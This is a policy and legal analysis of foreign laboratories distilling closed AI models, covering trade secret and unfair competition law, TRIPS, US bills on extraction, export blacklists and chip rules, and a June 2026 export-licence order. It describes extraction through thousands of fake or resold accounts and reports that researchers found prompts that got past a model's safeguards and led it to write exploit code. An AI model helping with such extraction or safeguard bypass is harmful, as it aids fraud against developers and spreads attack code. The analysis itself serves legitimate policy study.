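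The owner has a stronger claim once it has told a particular company to stay out. Facebook sent the firm Power Ventures a letter forbidding access and blocked its network address. Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on, and an appeals court held in 2016 that it no longer had authorisation. By this standard, xAI's reported use of personal accounts after Anthropic cut it off looks harder to defend than its use before the cutoff. An owner that identifies a copier should therefore send a formal letter as well as close its accounts. The damages may be modest, because the act compensates mainly for harm to computers and the cost of responding, not for the value of the model's answers.

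Britain's Computer Misuse Act is a criminal statute. Japan's law on unauthorised access mainly covers people who use someone else's password or exploit a security hole, so it fits stolen API keys better than new accounts opened under false names. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects data that a business accumulates and supplies to selected customers, even if the data is not secret. A model's owner might invoke it against someone who collects the model's answers by fraud, but the model generates each answer on request, so there is no accumulated stock of answers to protect.

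Unfair competition law differs widely between countries. England has no general claim for it, and American courts have mostly confined the old doctrine against taking a competitor's work to narrow cases such as breaking news. China's law helps model owners, at least on paper. Since October 2025 its Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to obtain or use a competitor's lawfully held data by fraud or by getting round technical controls, if this harms the competitor and disrupts the market. In a case that ended in 2025, Beijing courts also ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of its model for turning faces into cartoons. Because the company copied the model itself, the case does not settle whether imitating a model's behaviour is unfair.

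### Whether extraction is theft

Sokhansanj rejects the word "theft" because the copier takes neither the weights nor the code, and the model's answers are not the owner's property. He argues that if every breach of terms were theft, the concept would have no limit. Maldonado makes a similar point about legislation in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, arguing that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and often forbid harmless conduct.

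The counterargument is that fraudulent accounts change the case. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in general and bases its complaint on fake accounts and breaches of its terms and regional restrictions. *License to Distill*, published by Variant, an investment firm with a stake in the outcome, describes claims about training on outputs as relatively weak but claims about fake accounts and evaded bans as much stronger. The trade secrets act supports this to a point. Its list of improper means includes misrepresentation, so a laboratory that lies about its identity cannot easily claim that it was honestly studying a product it bought.

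However, lying to get an account proves only that the access was wrongful. The owner still has to show that the copier obtained a secret, and a customer who gives a false name gets the same answers as one who gives a real name. "Fraud" is therefore a more accurate word than "theft" for most of the conduct Anthropic describes. A court can punish fraud and forbid further access, but the owner would need a property right to have a good claim to the student model itself.

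### The developers' own training data

Critics answer that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. Klaassen (2026) points out in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that on 1 September the US Justice Department told a court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, which needs no licence. The security agencies issued their advisory against Chinese distillation eight days later.

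This argument is weaker in court than it sounds. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, so a company can believe that training on published text is fair use and still object when a customer lies to get an account. American courts sometimes refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly, but normally only if the misconduct concerns the dealings in dispute. A Chinese laboratory therefore could not usually escape liability by showing that Anthropic had wronged novelists.

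The argument does damage a copyright claim. A developer that has persuaded one court that training on books is fair use would struggle to persuade another that training on its chatbot's answers is not. It could argue that the two differ because a model trained on those answers competes directly with its own. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), a judge rejected fair use for a company that trained a legal research tool on a rival's material. But authors and publishers also say that AI models compete with them, so the developer's argument would strengthen their case.

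Contract claims raise the same problem when developers have ignored other companies' terms. Music publishers allege that Anthropic took lyrics from pirate libraries and scraped licensed lyrics sites, and Fortune (2026) notes that the user agreement of one such site, Musixmatch, forbids scraping. Anthropic could respond that its customers click to accept its terms, while a web scraper may never agree to any, and American courts do treat this difference as important. Yet a developer facing a claim over scraped text would want to argue, as Google did against Genius, that copyright law overrides website terms. If it won, companies that copy its models could use the ruling against its own ban on distillation.

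The consistent position is to judge everyone by how they obtained the material. A federal judge took roughly this approach to Anthropic in 2025, when he held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### A claim against a laboratory in Beijing

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers that a Beijing laboratory extracted its model through 5,000 accounts, many of them opened by a reseller in Singapore. The developer sues in California for breach of contract and trade secret misappropriation.

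Choice of law is unlikely to stop the claim. The developer can specify California law in its terms, and the US trade secrets act covers conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered it. In 2024 an appeals court applied this rule to worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had taken Motorola's secrets. Sending millions of requests to servers in California would probably count as an act in the United States. If the requests went to a data centre in Ireland, the developer would need another link to the United States.

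The court also needs jurisdiction over the laboratory. The terms may give it jurisdiction, but only if the laboratory accepted them, directly or through the reseller. Otherwise the developer has to argue that the laboratory deliberately targeted a Californian company, which is plausible when the laboratory broke through that company's restrictions thousands of times.

Next, the developer must formally deliver the lawsuit. China belongs to the Hague convention on serving documents abroad but does not accept service by post, so the papers go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take a year or more. American judges disagree about whether claimants may use email instead.

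The developer has its own account records, but the laboratory holds the training data. Chinese law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge may order disclosure anyway and, if the laboratory refuses, may treat the disputed facts as proved. The developer must also allege enough for its suit to reach that stage. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge twice dismissed xAI's suit over departing staff, most recently in June 2026, because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself had misappropriated trade secrets. Records that trace accounts to the laboratory's own researchers would help the developer avoid dismissal.

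The laboratory may not appear in court, in which case the developer can win by default. The claim is most likely to fail when the developer tries to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can enforce American judgments on the basis of reciprocity, and one in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment in 2017. But guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 excluded intellectual property and unfair competition judgments from its general approach, and it allows courts to refuse to enforce the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. Other countries also resist such awards. The English High Court refused to enforce SAS's $79 million judgment, partly because a British statute bars the enforcement of multiplied damages.

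Chinese courts are more likely to enforce an ordinary contract judgment than one for trade secrets, but the damages would probably be lower. Arbitration is more promising. Anthropic's commercial terms send disputes to arbitration, and China has belonged since 1987 to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. The developer would still have to prove that the arbitration clause bound the laboratory, which is difficult if the laboratory used accounts in other people's names.

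The effect of an American judgment also depends largely on where the laboratory keeps its assets. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States, so a judgment there could cost it money. A private company such as Moonshot probably has less property in the country, although a court might be able to seize payments from its American customers.

The developer could instead sue in Beijing under China's unfair competition law. Serving the defendant and enforcing a judgment would be much easier there, and a Chinese court could order that evidence be preserved. But the developer would have to show harm to its business and to market competition, even though it refuses to sell to Chinese customers. It would also be asking a Chinese court to penalise a leading national company during a dispute between the two governments.

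### Blocking imports and suing resellers

The US International Trade Commission can exclude goods from the country if their makers used unfair methods, including trade secret theft abroad. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the commission's power to exclude railway wheels made in China with an American company's secret process. The order takes effect at the border, so the winner does not have to collect anything in China. But in ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015) the same court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not digital files sent over the internet. The commission therefore cannot exclude a downloaded model. It might be able to exclude a robot or phone with the model installed, if the trade secret's owner could prove a violation.

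Suing the reseller is more practical. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to sell access to the company's AI service, and obtained an order to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In the example, the developer could sue the Singapore reseller for deceit or breach of contract, and Singapore's courts can order a business caught up in wrongdoing to disclose its customers' identities. That disclosure could provide the missing evidence linking the accounts to the laboratory. The lawsuit would also close one supply route, but it would not recover the student model, and the laboratory could find another reseller.

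### What TRIPS requires

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for all WTO members, including the United States, China, Japan, the UK and the EU. Article 39 requires them to protect secret information if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Members must let people who lawfully control such information stop others from acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

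A footnote defines these practices to include at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading someone else to commit either. It also covers third parties who knew of the wrongdoing or were grossly negligent in not knowing. The footnote applies only to secret information, so it does not help owners protect answers that any customer can buy, even though extraction usually breaks a contract.

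TRIPS does not mention reverse engineering, and its members can allow it. They can also decide whether a contract may forbid reverse engineering, whether a model's learned behaviour counts as information, and whether machine-generated text can have an author. TRIPS requires members to provide fair and effective court procedures but does not require them to enforce each other's judgments.

Only governments, not companies, can bring cases under TRIPS. The United States would have to show that China's law or courts fall short of the agreement, and one laboratory's misconduct would not prove that. China's trade secret law already contains the three conditions in Article 39. Even if the United States won, China could block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

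## Public lists, trade blacklists and sanctions in the United States

The US government can penalise a foreign laboratory without taking it to court, by cutting off its supplies, freezing its property or publicly naming it as a copier. In 2026 the White House promised to consider penalties for model extraction, and members of both houses of Congress proposed bills to create them. By early December the government appeared not to have blacklisted or sanctioned anyone for extraction. The measure that most threatened Chinese developers was a November rule on computing power, which applies whether or not they have copied a model.

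### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", Asia Times reported. He acknowledged that the copied models do not fully replicate the originals, but warned that copiers could remove security protections and mechanisms meant to keep a model's answers truthful and ideologically neutral.

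Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies who was copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last concerns punishment, and it does not oblige anyone to adopt a specific measure.

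IAPS called the memorandum a meaningful first step but pointed out that Kratsios had named no legal powers or enforcement plan. He had also not mentioned chips or the possibility that Chinese laboratories might rent them abroad.

### The House bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would create some of the missing mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, the day before the memorandum, after changing the bill to give the main responsibility to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department.

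The U.S. House of Representatives bill's definition of an attack covers extraction used to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, and it includes breaches of a term against training on outputs as well as fraud. The word "improve" is broad enough to cover a laboratory that uses the closed model only to grade its own model's attempts. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. A company that tests its product against a rival's model in the weeks before a launch could show some of the same signs, so the reliability of the inference depends on the officials' other evidence.

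Commerce would have 180 days to work with the other agencies that set export policy and assess who had carried out attacks and which resellers had supplied accounts. The assessment would also have to cover any help from foreign governments, the copiers' methods, the number of attempted attacks over the previous two years and the economic damage. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. Model owners could report attacks to the department voluntarily and in confidence.

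The Commerce Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and organisations that had conducted or directed an attack in the past year. That period may be too short. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, so a list drawn up on the deadline could leave Alibaba out unless it had attacked again. The list could also leave out DeepSeek, whose alleged campaign was earlier.

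The vote on the Entity List, the trade blacklist, has a similar problem. Within 210 days, the committee of agencies that controls the list would decide by majority whether to add copiers, the resellers that helped them, and affiliates with at least 50 per cent common ownership. But the bill refers only to those identified through routine monitoring after the first assessment. Read literally, it would limit the vote due on 30 July 2027 to those identified in the previous 30 days and exclude the laboratories named in the assessment itself. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it was still in the bill in June.

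The President could also impose blocking sanctions but would not have to. There are exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorised intelligence work.

FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, supports the bill, arguing that it would close a loophole that lets China get round chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This argument overstates what distillation can do, since a laboratory that copies a model this way still needs a pre-trained model and chips, but a good set of answers from the American model does let it get more out of the chips it has.

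### The Senate bill

In August 2026 two Republican senators, Hagerty and Scott of South Carolina, and two Democrats, Kim and Cortez Masto, introduced the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) has almost the same definition of an attack and the same assessment, but it would make the penalties mandatory.

| | House bill | BLADE Act |
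|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Public list | Attackers from the past year, published for up to five years | Attackers from the past year, with no limit on publication |
| Entity List | Agencies vote on those identified after the first assessment | Commerce must add everyone identified, including in the first assessment |
| Related companies | Affiliates, at 50 per cent ownership | Subsidiaries, at 50 per cent ownership |
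| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Way out | Officials can decline to act | The President can waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

The BLADE Act is weaker than the House bill against resellers. Suppose a Singaporean with no Chinese owners or partners sells Claude accounts to a laboratory in Beijing. Under the House bill, the agencies could vote to blacklist his firm for facilitating an attack. The BLADE Act's penalties apply only to a "person of concern", someone who is based in a country such as China, takes direction from a company there, or carries out extraction himself. An independent reseller may be none of these. Officials could argue that he works under the laboratory's direction, but a seller does not usually take direction from his customers just by filling their orders.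 IAPS has proposed adding similar wording to the House bill as a minor technical fix, but this would create the same gap.

Neither bill is confirmed as part of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual act to which Congress often attaches measures that might not pass alone. In June Huizenga offered his bill before the House Rules Committee as an amendment to a larger text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add it as "Division E". That label fits the defence bill, which usually has four divisions, but the amendment does not name the larger bill, and offering it does not mean that the House adopted it. The BLADE Act went to a Senate committee after its introduction.

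### What each penalty would do

Consider a laboratory in Beijing that publishes its models' weights, rents computers in Malaysia and has customers in Europe.

If the Commerce Department put the laboratory on the Entity List, the licence requirement for advanced chips would change little. Suppliers already need a licence to provide such chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even when the chips go to other countries, as the department's export control bureau confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 (BIS, 2026). The listing would extend the requirement to ordinary servers, software and components, and cautious suppliers might stop dealing with the laboratory altogether.

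Listing the laboratory would probably not restrict its subsidiaries for now. In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but that November it suspended the change for a year. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* notes that the department has since extended the suspension. Both bills address this gap by having officials list related companies, or at least vote on whether to list them.

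The Malaysian data centre would have to check whether any equipment it handed over was subject to US export controls. A listing alone might not end the lease, because Commerce has generally treated renting out computing time as a service and not as an export of the chip. Anyone could still download the laboratory's models, and the European customers could carry on as before, since the Entity List restricts sales to the laboratory and not purchases from it.

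A blocking order would do much more. It would freeze the laboratory's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the laboratory. Deliberate violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The laboratory would lose its American customers, cloud hosting and access to most dollar payments. American websites that distribute its models would probably have to remove its accounts.

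The order would affect foreign users mainly through the American companies they depend on. A European insurer with a copy of the model on its own servers could keep using it, because there would be no property under American control to freeze. But an American cloud company might have to refuse to run the model for the insurer, and a bank might have to refuse to process the insurer's dollar payments to the laboratory for support.

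American businesses would face the most uncertainty. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for US companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. These companies use the weights under a licence from the laboratory, and US sanctions law treats contracts and intellectual property as property that an order can block. However, the emergency powers act does not let the President restrict imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they halted restrictions on TikTok. Model weights are a file that anyone can copy, which supports treating them as informational materials, but they also work like a machine, which weakens the case. The Treasury could avoid the question by issuing a general licence that lets existing users continue.

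### The penalties that the government has held back

DeepSeek's case shows that a company may stay off the blacklist even after agencies vote to add it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a committee of several departments approved the blacklisting of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. In June 2026 the administration was still holding off, to avoid friction with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so the case against it was not about extraction.

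The delay was part of a broader halt. Commerce had added nothing to the Entity List since October 2025, according to the same Reuters report, as recounted in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026). A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in over ten years. One source said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. The bureau did not address the report directly but said it regularly used many tools, including the list. China's foreign ministry responded by repeating its opposition to such lists, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

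In July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, the Treasury threatened sanctions, but none appear to have followed. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Zhou thought Washington was relying instead on technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models.

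Commerce later blacklisted an Alibaba unit in Singapore, but over chips. Anthropic had by then accused Alibaba of the largest publicly known extraction campaign, so officials could have cited extraction too. A case based on chips may have been easier to prove, because shipments leave invoices and serial numbers. Export rules on chips also already exist, whereas no US law yet defines extraction.

### The November rule on overseas computing power

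The strongest action was a chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting computers remotely, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. IAPS had asked in the spring for action on remote access because of extraction, but the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy models. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the stated aim, which is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

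Under the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre later changes its use. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Commerce also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American parents can qualify for an exclusion.

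"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them, counted across any linked data centres. That is still enough to exploit a large set of extracted answers. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and Lambert's upper estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns was 400 billion tokens. Fine-tuning a model like V3 on all of them would take

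6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 9 × 10²² operations

If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would finish in about three and a half days. V3's entire training run, at 2.8 million chip hours, would take them about five months.

The rule therefore hardly affects training on a closed model's answers, but it does affect the pre-training of very large models and long runs of reinforcement learning, which those answers cannot replace. This fits with reports that Moonshot expected longer gaps between its releases if it lost its overseas computers. The rule could slow a copier considerably, but it would slow an honest Chinese developer just as much, so it gives copiers no reason to stop.

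It has also shifted burdens to third countries. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to companies on US blacklists. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

Commerce brought in the rule without first consulting the public, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked data centres together. The firm also thinks some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute, which matters to data centres that thought they were following the law.

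### Objections to the bills

Maldonado supports the House bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service, so she would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The bill already counts a broken term only if that term specifically forbids using the model or its outputs to build or improve another model. A customer who broke Anthropic's wider ban on competing products by selling a document-search tool would therefore not be an attacker.

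The definition matters more in the BLADE Act because the penalties are mandatory. Suppose a Canadian graduate student in Montreal opens an account in her own name and trains a small model on Claude's answers for her thesis. She has broken a term against training, which the bill counts as an attack, and because she is a foreigner, she is also a person of concern. If Commerce identified her, the President would have to freeze any property she has in the United States or tell Congress in writing why he would not. An American student who did the same would face no penalty under the bill. Officials would presumably ignore the Canadian student, but Congress could remove the risk by adopting Maldonado's definition, or by setting a minimum scale and exempting academic research.

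The second weakness is that neither bill sets a standard of proof for the public list or gives the accused a chance to respond before publication. Maldonado expects officials to rely on what AI companies tell them, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. But under the bills, Commerce could not publish a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so a company could get a competitor listed and keep the supporting records secret.

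Supporters can answer that existing sanctions are no more transparent, since, as Just Security points out, they often rest on classified files. Just Security argues that the bill's reports to Congress would be an improvement because they would describe each laboratory's methods and how much distillation had contributed to its models. Those findings would be valuable, but a report due 30 days after the assessment is unlikely to establish how much distillation contributed, because that requires access to training data in China.

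The government could also lose in court if its evidence is weak. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Defense Department's designation of Xiaomi, a phone maker, as a Chinese military company because the department had offered so little support for it. Lawyers for a listed laboratory would point to errors like the impossible dates in the September advisory. Congress has largely shielded Entity List decisions from ordinary court review, so a laboratory would have a better chance challenging the new public list or a blocking order than an Entity List decision.

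Just Security accepts cloud companies' concern about the cost of compliance and recommends wind-down periods and licences for harmless dealings. Compliance is difficult partly because each measure has its own test of ownership. The Entity List currently applies to named companies. Blocking sanctions automatically extend to any company in which blocked parties together own at least half. The November rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean start-up could pass the first two tests and fail the third. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to track these differences, but a small one may turn away every customer whose share register includes a Chinese name.

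The safe harbours that Maldonado wants for research would fill a gap in the House bill. The bill covers only closed models and excludes any training that the owner permits, but it does not protect researchers when the owner refuses. An owner could refuse because it dislikes the research, for example a study that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to find out which biases carry over.

IAPS wants Congress to make the bill tougher by barring federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exemptions for research and national security. It also wants Congress to declare that anyone identified under the bill has engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which would help open the way to sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property. This declaration would settle by statute a point that model owners might well lose in court, and it would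 also attach the label of theft to the Montreal student.

### Automatic penalties or bargaining power

A Just Security article defends the House bill's optional sanctions, arguing that discretion gives the President leverage. If the President can delay a penalty, attach conditions to it or combine it with talks, a laboratory has a reason to close its false accounts and offer verifiable commitments. A mandatory penalty would remove that reason. The article recommends starting with the Entity List and keeping blocking sanctions in reserve.

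This assumes that the government would use the threat to stop extraction. The reported reason for sparing DeepSeek was the broader relationship with Beijing, which also involves tariffs and minerals. A laboratory has little reason to change its behaviour if its fate depends on a trade negotiation. For example, it might think it has a 60 per cent chance of being blacklisted if it keeps copying and a 50 per cent chance if it stops, because officials also suspect it of helping the army. Stopping would then reduce its risk by only ten percentage points. If a listing would cost it $100 million, stopping saves it an expected $10 million, which may be less than the copied answers are worth.

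Automatic penalties would link the punishment more closely to the conduct, but they could be too rigid. A laboratory that had already suffered the full penalty would gain nothing by stopping, unless the law gave it a way off the list. The BLADE Act has no such procedure of its own. Commerce lets companies petition for removal from the Entity List, and the President could use his waiver, but neither route specifies what a laboratory would have to do to qualify.

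The two bills are closer than "may" and "must" suggest. Under the BLADE Act the President could still spare a laboratory, and officials could avoid the issue by not identifying it. The main difference is that the President would have to certify his reasons for sparing a laboratory to Congress. In DeepSeek's case, the public learned of the decision from anonymous sources months after the vote. Congress could keep most of the leverage and still require an explanation. It could make a listing automatic after, say, 90 days unless the laboratory met published conditions, such as closing its false accounts and letting an independent auditor examine its training data. It could leave blocking sanctions to the President.

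## Export licences for access to AI models

Export licences let a government decide in advance which foreigners may use a model, whereas blacklists and sanctions punish a laboratory after it has copied one. The United States first tried licensing access in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models worldwide, and the department withdrew the requirement after 18 days. Officials cited hacking, not copying, as their reason, but if the power is lawful, they could also use it against extraction.

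### What counts as an export

US export rules for civilian items with military uses cover goods, software and technology. Technology roughly means the information required to develop, make or use something. *§ 734.13 Export*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, such as a crate of chips or an emailed design. The definition also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the SLAC research laboratory in California, explains that letting someone read a plan can count as a release, and that the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of citizenship. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

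A model's weights are a file, so sending them abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first export control specifically on weights. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster notes that the chip rule of November 2026 formally deleted it.

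A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives neither the weights nor the program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered similar services in three advisory opinions. The first concluded that renting out computing capacity was outside the export rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The second, from 2011, concerned foreign administrators who maintain a cloud company's systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the company needed no deemed export licence for them because it shipped nothing and so was not the exporter. The third considered online shops whose customers run a program on the seller's server without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). As the lawyer DeButts (2014) summarised the result, letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to that person.

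Sending a model's answer to a foreign user could be an export if the answer contained controlled technology, such as unpublished instructions for making a restricted chip, even if giving the user access to the model was not. Very few answers contain such technology.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

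On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes its requirement that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign persons inside the United States, such as a Canadian nurse on a work visa in Texas, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The usual definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, so under it a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California could have kept her access.

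Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

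Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it needs a licence for particular dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, often before it issues a public rule. The article calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

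Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said Commerce had never used the first power before. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

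### Why officials acted

Journalists saw the letters, so the main terms are well documented, but the reasons behind them are less certain. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei reportedly argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic later said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

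Accounts conflict over what happened before the release. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release. Both sources are anonymous and have a side in the dispute. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relies on one person familiar with Anthropic for the claim that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

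Several outlets also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with senior officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would not confirm this when he testified to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

The link between the export limits and copying rests on a single source. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Albergotti adds that China could try to distil the model,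 but does not attribute this concern to his source.

Later accounts stated the story with more certainty. Nolan writes that the group used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, a detail missing from Albergotti's article. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) presents distillation as the concern behind the controls, though it notes that the account has only one source. None of the passages quoted from Lutnick's letter mentions copying. The case is therefore good evidence of how a licence for model access works, but it does little to show that the government has used one to stop extraction.

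### The trusted partners and the return of access

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list reportedly had about 100 organisations (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), all of them American (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

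Fable stayed under the original order, so Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, became available again first. A French engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos, but her former colleagues at a utility in Lyon could use neither model.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. It accepted much the same restriction without a publicly known licence order.

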